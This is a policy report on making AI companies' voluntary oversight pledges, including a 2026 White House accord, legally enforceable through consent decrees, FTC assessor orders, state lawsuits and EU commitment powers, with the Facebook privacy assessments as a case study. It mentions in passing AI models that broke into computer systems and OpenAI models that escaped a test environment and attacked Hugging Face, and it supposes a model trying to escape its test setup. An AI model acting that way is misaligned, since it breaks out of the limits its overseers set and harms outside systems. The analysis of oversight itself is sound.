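# Consent decrees and corporate monitorships as a way to make AI firms' agreed oversight enforceable

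## Consent decrees, monitors and the promises AI firms have made

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have an outside auditor check their safety controls. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Their promise is an example of agreed oversight, which is outside checking that a firm has promised to accept but no law requires, and a firm can usually take such a promise back.

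Consent decrees and corporate monitorships can make a promise of this kind legally enforceable. A consent decree (or consent judgment) is a court order whose terms the parties negotiated, and it binds the defendant like any other judgment. In a monitorship, an outside person or team checks whether a company is complying with a settlement or court order, and reports on it. American courts and agencies have used these tools for decades on banks and carmakers, and more recently on technology companies. Meta has been under a privacy order, the 2020 Facebook order, since April 2020, and was the subject of a court judgment in August 2026.

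### The September 2026 accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's new term for AI of every kind. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it is two pages long, with one page for signatures. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length.

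The first layer is internal controls. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend, both in training and after release. The text singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the companies must also ensure that their models do not break into computer systems. (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents in the preceding months.) In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes those that do not. In the third, the company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same thing. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone below it.

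The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The four layers also don't specify who picks the auditor or which models or records the auditor may examine. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no layer provides for sharing it with the government or the public. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues more generally in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

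The accord states no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. It has no enforcer either. When Trump spoke to reporters about catching those who misuse AI models, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brings cases against companies for deceiving consumers. Trump was talking about misuse of the models, not about a signatory failing to hire its auditor.

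The accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but press accounts from that day record no definition from him. His other remarks come closest to one. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said they understand they have to do it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the document to "a constitution", though courts ordinarily enforce a constitution. On this reading, the accord relies on the companies' conscience and reputation, and to some extent on their wish not to disappoint the president. Safety advocates replied that being morally binding does not make the accord enforceable.

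In the accord's defence, nobody presented it as final. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was a start, and the text says that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump also gave a practical reason for keeping outsiders at a distance. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he said, because they are so complex. Monitors in other industries have met similar arguments against giving them access.

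Trump did appoint people to look after the accord. In early October he named the leaders of a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, including the FTC chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and runs its working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or a "failure to take responsibility". But their first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

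The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies set some on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how and when it will put the technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

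These dates make the promises easier to check, since a company will either have an auditor by New Year's Day or not, but they make the promises no more binding. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so a company could be negotiating the scope of an audit before it has settled what the auditor will measure.

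### How the 2023 promises fared

The White House has collected promises from AI companies before. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024 as the sixteenth. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord were among them, SpaceX being the exception. The commitments covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and guarding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. (Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model.)

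In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched documents each company had published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one. A company scored one point for each indicator with sufficient evidence and zero for the rest.

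The average score was 54% (52% in an August 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest item by far was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Those eleven included Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord.

These scores measure disclosure, which is only a rough guide to conduct. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and it may have good security reasons for not publishing. The companies had not promised to publish what they did, except in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to protect model weights fits some of the companies badly, because they barely develop models. The study also has no comparison group of companies under enforceable promises, so it cannot show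 whether a penalty would have raised the scores.

More than a year after most of the companies signed, a careful outsider could not tell whether they had kept their word on about half of their promises. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no one assigned to monitor them. They recommend precise wording and public verification, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing. The 2026 accord improves on its predecessor in one respect, by having an outside auditor check a company's controls as a whole. But the public would learn what the auditor found only if the company chose to publish it.

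### Five instruments that bind a company

American law has several ways of holding a company to terms it has accepted. The table describes how the five most relevant here usually work. "Outsider" means anyone outside the company who must check on it under those terms.

| Instrument | Who signs | Is a judge involved? | Who appoints the outsider | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consent order | The company and the FTC, whose commissioners vote to accept the deal | No | The company, usually with the approval of FTC staff | The government sues in federal court for civil penalties |
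| Court-entered consent decree | The company and whoever is suing it, often a federal agency or a state | Yes. A judge reviews the terms and enters them as a judgment | The judge, often from names the parties put forward, or the parties under the decree's terms | The other side asks the judge to hold the company in contempt |
| Guilty plea with probation | The company and prosecutors | Yes. A judge accepts the plea and passes sentence | The judge, as a condition of probation, or prosecutors under the plea agreement | The judge can tighten the probation, or revoke it and pass a new sentence |
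| Deferred prosecution agreement | The company and prosecutors, who file charges but drop them later if the company keeps its terms | Slightly. A judge approves the delay of the trial but has little say over the terms | Prosecutors, usually from candidates the company proposes | Prosecutors take the filed charges to trial |
| Non-prosecution agreement | The company and prosecutors, who file no charges if the company keeps its terms | No | Prosecutors, usually from candidates the company proposes | Prosecutors can file the charges they had held back |

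Contempt, in the second row, is a court's power to punish or coerce a party that disobeys its order. A judge can, for example, fine a company for each day it fails to comply. Under the agreements in the last two rows, prosecutors themselves ordinarily decide whether the company has breached the terms. If they decide that it has, they have a strong case, because companies normally admit to a written statement of facts when they sign, and prosecutors can use that admission against them.

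Suppose one of the six companies hires its auditor and then refuses to hand over the records of a training run. Under the accord, the auditor can do little more than complain to the board committee or resign, and the White House can do little more than express its displeasure. If the company had made the same promise in a consent decree, the agency that was party to it could go back to the judge, who could order the company to produce the records and fine it until it did. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the company would risk a criminal trial by withholding them.

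That comparison assumes that the order requires the company to hand over such records. The order's access clause determines this by listing the people, premises, records and systems that the outsider may examine. If training records are not on the list, the company can refuse to provide them and still comply with the order.

All five instruments are awkward for AI because each settles an accusation. The company accepts terms to end an FTC complaint, a lawsuit or a criminal case. The government cannot use any of them merely to make a company's promise enforceable.

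### Auditors, assessors and monitors

The accord refers to an "auditor", while FTC orders require an assessor and settlements with prosecutors often provide for a monitor. All three are outsiders who check on a company, which generally pays them. They differ in where their authority comes from and who reads their reports.

An ordinary auditor works under a contract with the company. The contract sets what the auditor examines, the report goes to the company's management or board, and the company can decline to renew. Financial auditors are in a stronger position because the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited and sets standards for the work. The safety auditors in the accord are currently ordinary auditors without that legal backing.

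An assessor is an outside firm that periodically reviews a company's compliance program, typically every two years, as required by an FTC order. The company hires the assessor, but the order specifies what the review must cover, and the FTC can obtain the result. A company that dropped its assessor would be violating the order.

A monitor is an outside person or team, appointed under a settlement or court order, who watches a firm's compliance, often for two or three years. Monitors read documents, interview staff and visit sites, and they recommend changes that the company must normally either adopt or answer with an alternative. They report to the company and to the prosecutors, agency or court behind the order. A court-appointed monitor answers to the court, whereas the monitor in a deferred prosecution agreement serves under a contract between the company and the prosecutors.

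Appointing a monitor instead of an assessor does not guarantee a better check, because either can be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the firm they are checking. An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be gentle, and so does a monitor whose law firm would like the company, or others like it, as a client. Even a monitor with no such hopes may depend on the company's staff to explain what the records mean.

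Two questions therefore need answers before anyone recommends consent decrees or monitorships for AI developers. The first is whether these tools can make agreed oversight enforceable at all, given that they require an accusation and the companies have made promises. The second is whether the monitors that courts and prosecutors have used had real access to the companies they watched and real independence from them.

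## Turning a voluntary promise into an enforceable order

If an AI developer and a government agency jointly asked an American judge to sign an order making the developer's promise of outside audits binding, the judge would have to refuse, because courts decide disputes and the two parties would have none if they agreed about everything.

### The need for a real dispute

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court applied that limit strictly in United States v. Johnson (1943). A tenant had sued his landlord for charging more than wartime rent control allowed, and the trial judge dismissed the case because he thought the rent-control law unconstitutional. But the landlord had arranged the suit. The tenant had sued under a false name at the landlord's request and had never met his own lawyer or read his complaint. The Supreme Court threw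 out the judgment because the two sides had never really opposed each other. An agency that sued an AI developer by arrangement, purely to turn an audit pledge into a judgment, would risk the same result.

Parties with a genuine dispute have much more freedom. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986) (also known as *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland*). Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city over promotions, and the city, which had already lost similar cases, agreed to split 66 promotions to lieutenant evenly between minority and other firefighters. The firefighters' union objected, citing a clause in the civil rights statute that seemed to stop judges from ordering promotions for people who had not personally suffered discrimination. The Court upheld the decree six to three, reasoning that the duties in a consent decree come from the parties'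 agreement, so a decree may go further than what a judge could have ordered after a trial.

The Court set limits on consent decrees. Because a judge is more than "a recorder of contracts", a decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear. It must also fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. It cannot impose duties on anyone who has not agreed to it.

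A developer could therefore agree to give an auditor ongoing access to its training records even if no consumer-protection law would let a judge order that. But those records have to be relevant to the complaint. If a state sues only over children's data, a settlement can easily require an outside check on how the company handles that data, but a check on whether its models could help someone build a weapon would be hard to justify. Many developers also rent their computing power, and a decree against the developer alone would not require the cloud company to share its own logs.

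The Court quoted a brief by a group of cities on why parties might choose a consent decree over an ordinary contract. Someone enforcing a contract may have to prove many facts to show that it is valid, whereas someone enforcing a decree can skip most of that proof. The court that entered the decree can also supervise it for years and has more ways to respond to a breach.

The constitutional rule does not apply to FTC consent orders, because no judge enters them. But the FTC Act allows the agency to issue a complaint only when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law.

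### How judges review a settlement

A judge reviewing a proposed decree does not ask whether it is the best one available. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, established this rule for its district courts in SEC v. Citigroup (2014). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a fund of mortgage-backed securities. The bank agreed to pay $285 million without admitting the allegations. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal because the parties had given him too little evidence to tell whether it was fair, adequate, reasonable and in the public interest.

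The appeals court held that the district judge had used the wrong test. The correct test, quoted in Burr & Forman's *Second Circuit Reverses SDNY In SEC-Citigroup Settlement Case*, is whether the decree is "fair and reasonable" and whether the "public interest would not be disserved". To judge fairness, the court should check at least that the decree is lawful, that its terms are clear, that it resolves the claims actually made and that it involved no improper collusion. The law firm Mintz concluded that judges cannot second-guess an agency's policy choices, such as settling without an admission. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc.*, likewise interpreted the decision as confining review mainly to proper procedure.

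Rakoff approved the settlement that August with visible reluctance. "They who must be obeyed have spoken", he wrote in *SEC v. Citi Opinion Approving Settlement* (2014), before noting that the appeals court no longer required proof of "adequacy".

If an agency accepted an AI audit clause that gave no access to training records, a judge following Citigroup would have little ground for rejecting it as inadequate. Judge Timothy Kelly showed similar deference when he approved the Facebook privacy settlement in 2020. A judge could object to a vague clause, such as one promising "appropriate access" without defining it. But the people who negotiate the decree have to make it strong, since the judge is unlikely to do so.

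### Treating a broken pledge as deception

The most direct way to find a real dispute is to accuse the company of lying. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers. Seven AI companies announced voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could already enforce those commitments under Section 5's ban on deception.

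The argument starts from past cases in which the FTC repeatedly charged companies with falsely claiming to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The agency has also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's codes. The AI companies made their promises in public, and some repeated them on their websites, where customers could read them. The FTC judges a promise by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer, so careful hedging may not protect a company. State attorneys general have almost identical powers under their own consumer laws.

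All of this is legally sound, but the 2023 promises make a poor test case. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the item closest to outside oversight concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Companies promised a testing regime "including drawing on independent domain experts" for major public releases. A company that consulted no outsiders would break that promise, but one that let two sympathetic professors test the finished model for an afternoon could plausibly claim to have kept it. The promise also applies only to models "overall more powerful" than the company's current best, and the company makes that comparison itself.

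Other commitments are even harder to break because their wording is vague. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information and to "prioritize" research on social risks. The 2023 article acknowledges that such wording leaves them leeway. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, found the text vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines, and urged the companies to add independent audits.

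The Safe Harbor cases were easier because a company either had a current certification or did not. The September 2026 accord's promise to hire an auditor can be checked the same way. If a company tells its customers in January that it has an auditor when it has none, the FTC has a simple case. A case against a company whose auditor saw too little would be much harder.

The FTC would also need proof of a breach, which the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in the public record do not provide. Unlike outside researchers, the agency can compel a company to hand over internal documents, but it must first decide to investigate. Besides proving a breach, the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. It normally presumes this for express claims, but a company might argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a pledge its chief executive made to the president. That argument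 would be weaker if the company had used the pledge to sell its models to banks or hospitals.

The biggest gap in this approach is that a company can openly abandon its promise. If it announces before its next release that it no longer admits outside auditors, it is probably not deceiving anyone from then on. Section 5 prohibits a company from pretending to keep its promise, which is narrower than requiring it to keep the promise.

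### The Rytr reversal

The FTC's approach to AI cases has also changed since 2023. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review all its final orders and consent decrees and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first order to be set aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, was one against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

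Rytr sold an AI writing tool that customers could use to generate product reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving customers the means to deceive consumers, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled by agreeing to an order that it stop offering review writing. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He had become chairman by December 2025, when the commission set the order aside, about a year after approving it.

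The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the reasons. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of any plan to do so. The tool also had honest uses, such as producing a first draft that a real customer could edit. The commission concluded that Rytr had not broken the law, and that the original order therefore protected nobody and burdened innovation.

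This reasoning barely weakens the deception argument. The FTC had blamed Rytr for what its customers might do, whereas a developer that advertises an audit and then blocks it has misled people itself. The commission also wrote that companies should answer for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do. A promise of an audit is a similar claim, though it concerns oversight rather than capabilities.

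The reversal does show how easily the FTC can undo a consent order. The commission may reopen an order whenever it believes the public interest requires it. It normally has to notify the company and give it 30 days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the change and waived that right. No judge had to approve the change. An AI developer would presumably also agree to drop an audit order it disliked. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force for the September 2026 accord, which could make the agency more eager to police the companies' promises or more reluctant to embarrass its partners.

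### The state suits against OpenAI

Attorneys general in several states have already brought the necessary lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and California sued in November. Any of these cases could end in a consent judgment that includes outside oversight, although the states have mostly asked for other remedies.

In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, among many other claims. The office seeks damages, up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a permanent ban on the deceptive practices and on collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It does not ask for a monitor or auditor, but it does make the standard request for any other relief the court thinks appropriate. Under Firefighters v. Cleveland, a settlement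 can also go beyond the relief requested. Because the complaint challenges OpenAI's safety testing, a settlement clause letting an outsider check that testing would fall well within the scope of the case.

Florida came closer to asking for outside oversight in September. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the attorney general considers OpenAI unable to regulate its own technology properly. He asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a halt to new models without "independent guardrails", and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* describes a requirement for "independent safety approvals". An outsider whose approval OpenAI needed would have much more power than an auditor who only writes reports. OpenAI answered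 that it supports practical AI policies and additional safeguards. To win such an injunction over the company's opposition, a state ordinarily has to show that it will probably win the case, which is difficult at such an early stage.

The October suits come from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts. The states use the broken-promise argument, citing OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research as evidence that its image of safety was a façade. Iowa adds a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. According to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026), the states want fines of up to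 $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models.

Alabama has opened an investigation instead of suing. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he has subpoenaed the company's documents. He and a coalition of other states had demanded that OpenAI stop the tests in which its models hacked other systems until it could show that it can run such tests in a controlled way. An outside evaluator would be an obvious choice to judge whether OpenAI had shown this.

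California's suit may be the best fit for a broad access clause. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk. A claim about how a company develops its models gives the parties a good reason to negotiate over training records. Most of the other suits, however, focus on children, suicide and bad advice from chatbots. An attorney general who had obtained money and better protection for children might well give up model audits to reach a settlement.

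### Conditions attached to OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had already obtained promises from OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object, and they asked for the promises in return.

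According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit kept control of the new company, and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains similar terms and more detail about who gets access to what information, which the table shows.

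| Who | What they get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | An effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | It is a committee of the nonprofit's board |
| The committee's chair | A seat as observer at all the company's board and committee meetings, and the safety information the board receives | He learns what the company tells its board |
| California's attorney general | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with a nonprofit board committee twice a year, plus 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes | No stated right to inspect models or training records |
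| Experts hired by the attorney general | Payment by the nonprofit for their reasonable costs | They review only the changes that require notice |
| The public | An annual report on progress toward the mission | The company writes it |

The memorandum requires 21 days' notice of a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. It does not require notice of plans to train a dangerous model. The nonprofit also gets access to the company's research, models and staff, but for the purpose of pursuing its own mission. California's attorney general has separate powers to investigate charities, so his office could demand more than the table lists. Still, the memorandum does not require OpenAI to admit an independent auditor.

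The memorandum is easier to enforce than the 2026 accord but harder to enforce than a consent decree. OpenAI can end it only with the other side's written agreement, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But the memorandum states no penalty, and no judge has entered it as a judgment. If OpenAI broke a term, the attorney general would have to prove the breach and obtain a court order. OpenAI could be held in contempt only if it then violated that order.

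There is some evidence that the terms have given the safety committee real influence. Not For Private Gain (2026), which regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, reviewed the public record in September. It found that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. The committee's requests for more information had also delayed other models.

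The group's other findings are less encouraging. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and outsiders could not tell whether the committee had known of earlier failures. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. OpenAI had not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right. It also had not named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, with the deadline a month away. Every nonprofit director except Kolter still sat on the company's board too, so largely the same people were running the company and overseeing it.

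The great advantage of approval conditions is that nobody needs to accuse the company of anything, but they work only when a company needs permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are not controlled by charities, so a charity regulator has no similar power over them. The conditions also did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit. The memorandum preserved both sides' rights in other litigation, and California's attorney general sued the company a little over a year after his office signed it.

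### Undertakings and European commitments

In some countries a company can make its promise directly to a court. Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court in August 2024 because X, the social media company, was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. The regulator used its power to seek urgent orders when people's data rights are at risk. Within days X gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise whose breach can be contempt of court. It agreed to stop using posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August that year. In September it agreed to keep to those terms permanently, and the case ended without a ruling on whether X had broken the law.

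The speed is impressive, but the regulator still needed a dispute to bring to court. The undertaking also only prohibited certain conduct by X, without appointing anyone to check compliance from inside the company. A developer could in principle give an undertaking to admit an auditor, and the threat of contempt would then back the auditor's requests.

European Union law goes further, because a regulator can itself make a company's offer binding. Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition-enforcement law, the European Commission first sets out its concerns, and the company may then offer commitments to address them. The Commission can make these commitments binding without finding that the company broke the law, and can fine the company if it later breaks them. Amazon ended two investigations this way in December 2022, with an independent trustee to monitor its compliance.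 The EU's top court held in the Alrosa case (2010) that such commitments may go beyond what the Commission could have imposed itself, a rule similar to the one in Firefighters v. Cleveland.

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar power over the largest online platforms once it has opened proceedings. In August 2024 the Commission bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards program from the EU. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance with the act.

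Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is the most relevant provision for AI developers. Before the Commission demands changes from the maker of a very capable general-purpose model, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding without accusing the company of breaking the law. Lawyers could argue over whether admitting an auditor counts as such a measure, but the FTC has no similar tool, and Article 93 comes closer than any American power to what the developer and the agency wanted at the start.

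### From a refused audit to a court order

Suppose a developer pledges on its website and in its sales material for hospitals that an independent auditor will examine its safety controls and training records before every major release. In February the auditor asks for the logs of a training run in which the model tried to escape its test environment. The developer refuses, citing trade secrets, and the auditor resigns. The developer releases the model in March and leaves the pledge online.

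A state attorney general hears about the resignation and subpoenas the auditor's emails. A confidentiality clause in the auditor's contract would not normally defeat a subpoena. The emails show exactly what the auditor requested and how the company refused. The attorney general sues under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company told hospitals it had completed a check that it had blocked. The complaint describes the missing training logs in detail, because a settlement about access to such logs must fall within the scope of the complaint.

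The company has decent defences and might win. It can argue that a summary of the logs satisfied the pledge, or that no hospital relied on it. But a trial would expose its internal messages, so it offers to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The parties draft a consent judgment requiring the company to give a new auditor complete training logs within ten working days of a request, with a procedure for protecting trade secrets. They have opposed each other in earnest, unlike the parties to the landlord's arranged suit in Johnson. The state judge applies that state's version of the rules, finds the terms clear and lawful, and signs the judgment.

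A year later the company refuses the new auditor's request. This time the attorney general needs only the order, the request and proof of the refusal. He does not have to show what hospitals believed or what the company meant by its pledge. The company can ask the judge to change the order, but it can no longer end its duty by editing its website.

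## FTC assessors and the Facebook orders

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has been under two FTC consent orders that required an outside assessor to review its privacy program. The first assessor was still reporting favourably after a political consultancy had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The FTC then wrote a far more detailed order, and the next assessor was much more critical. Because both orders covered the same company and subject, comparing them is probably the best available test of what an assessor can do.

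### The 2012 order

The FTC's first case against Facebook was about privacy settings that did not do what the company said. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* recounts the charges. Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their information but shared it with outside app developers anyway. It had also left photos and videos accessible after people deleted their accounts and made some private information public without warning.

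Facebook settled the FTC's case under an order issued in July 2012. The order banned the company from misrepresenting how it protected users' information and required it to get users' express consent before sharing more than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy program and hire an assessor to review it every two years. It chose the accounting firm PwC, which was also assessing Google under a similar order.

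FTC officials often called these reviews audits and had high hopes for them. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, expected auditors to check whether companies were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, later compared such hopes with the published results in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018). She pointed out that the orders required an "assessment" without properly defining the word. Facebook had to send its later assessments to the agency only if the agency asked for them.

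### PwC's favourable reports

A personality quiz app on Facebook collected data on its users and their friends, and its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew about this by December 2015, when The Guardian reported it. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for 2015 to 2017 that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained a copy of the assessment through a freedom-of-information request (EPIC 2018), but redactions make it hard to tell whether PwC missed the episode or knew of it and decided that it did not matter.

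FTC staff did spot a different weakness. In emails that EPIC (2018) obtained through a lawsuit, they complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the privacy effects of buying other companies, and they raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. The reply, which EPIC (2018) also published, explained that nine assertions and 61 supporting controls defined Facebook's privacy program, that acquired companies came under those controls once Facebook had built their technology into its own products, and that PwC had received the paperwork.

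PwC reached a very different conclusion in 2019. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, the firm found that Facebook had not properly authorised the developers building products on its platform and lacked an appropriate procedure for handling privacy incidents, such as misuse of data by outsiders. PwC said it could not complete the review but would have judged the controls ineffective if it had. By then the scandal was public, Congress had questioned Zuckerberg, and the FTC was more than a year into its own investigation. PwC was evidently able to write a critical report under the 2012 order, but it did so only after many others had criticised the company.

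### How a weak program could pass

Gray's explanation starts with the attestation, the kind of review that Facebook and Google chose. The company's managers choose the criteria and make written statements about their privacy controls, and the assessor looks for evidence to support those statements. An assessor can therefore honestly approve a poor program if it matches the managers' description. A security expert quoted by Gray compares this to a high jumper who designs his own bar and gets someone to certify that he has cleared it. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* makes the same criticism and adds that PwC appeared to concede the point to The New York Times.

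The tests could also be superficial. To auditors, "testing" a control can mean just asking employees about it. Gray gives the example of a company with a rule against weak passwords. A lenient assessor confirms that the rule exists, while a stricter one tries to set up an account with a weak password. For Google, PwC checked seven very general points, including that the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it.

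Gray also found important omissions. The published reports gave no sign that PwC had traced where users' data went, inside or outside the companies. Accountants already had a detailed set of privacy principles to measure companies against, but both companies used customised checklists instead. PwC's first report on Google covered a period when the FTC was investigating the company for tracking Safari users, but the public version did not mention the case.

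Gray worked from redacted reports and never saw PwC's contracts with the companies, so some of the testing may have been better than it looks. A stricter review could also have missed Cambridge Analytica, because Facebook's own rules for years let apps collect data about users' friends, and the developer passed the data on outside Facebook's systems. But an assessor who had mapped the data flows would at least have seen huge amounts of personal information going to outside developers, and could have asked how Facebook checked on them. A former employee said in 2018 that years earlier he had urged senior executives, without success, to use Facebook's contractual right to audit developers.

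A weak assessment can even protect the company. In a 2015 case against LifeLock, an identity-protection firm, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in dissent that the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Her view did not prevail, but any company with a favourable report can make the same argument.

The September 2026 accord on AI has much the same flaw as PwC's reviews, since it too lets the company set the standard for its own audit.

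### The 2020 order, clause by clause

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and to have its 2012 FTC order rewritten. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) contains both agreements. The new rules are in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which the commission issued on its own authority four days after a judge signed the court's order. Splitting the settlement between two orders later caused a dispute.

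The penalty was for breaking the 2012 order. Most of the new clauses address particular weaknesses in the old arrangement, as the table shows.

| Earlier weakness | What the 2020 order requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PwC relied on managers' statements | No finding may rest "primarily" on such statements. The assessor must list the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding and explain why they are enough | The assessor may still use managers' statements as supporting evidence |
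| Facebook chose the criteria | The order lists what the privacy program must contain. The assessor must judge each part and identify gaps | Facebook still designs the individual controls |
| An assessor might never hear of a known problem | Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, must not mislead the assessor and must hand over all relevant material | Facebook may withhold legally privileged material |
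| The FTC received later reports only if it asked | Facebook must send the FTC every report within ten days of completion | The public has no right to the full report |
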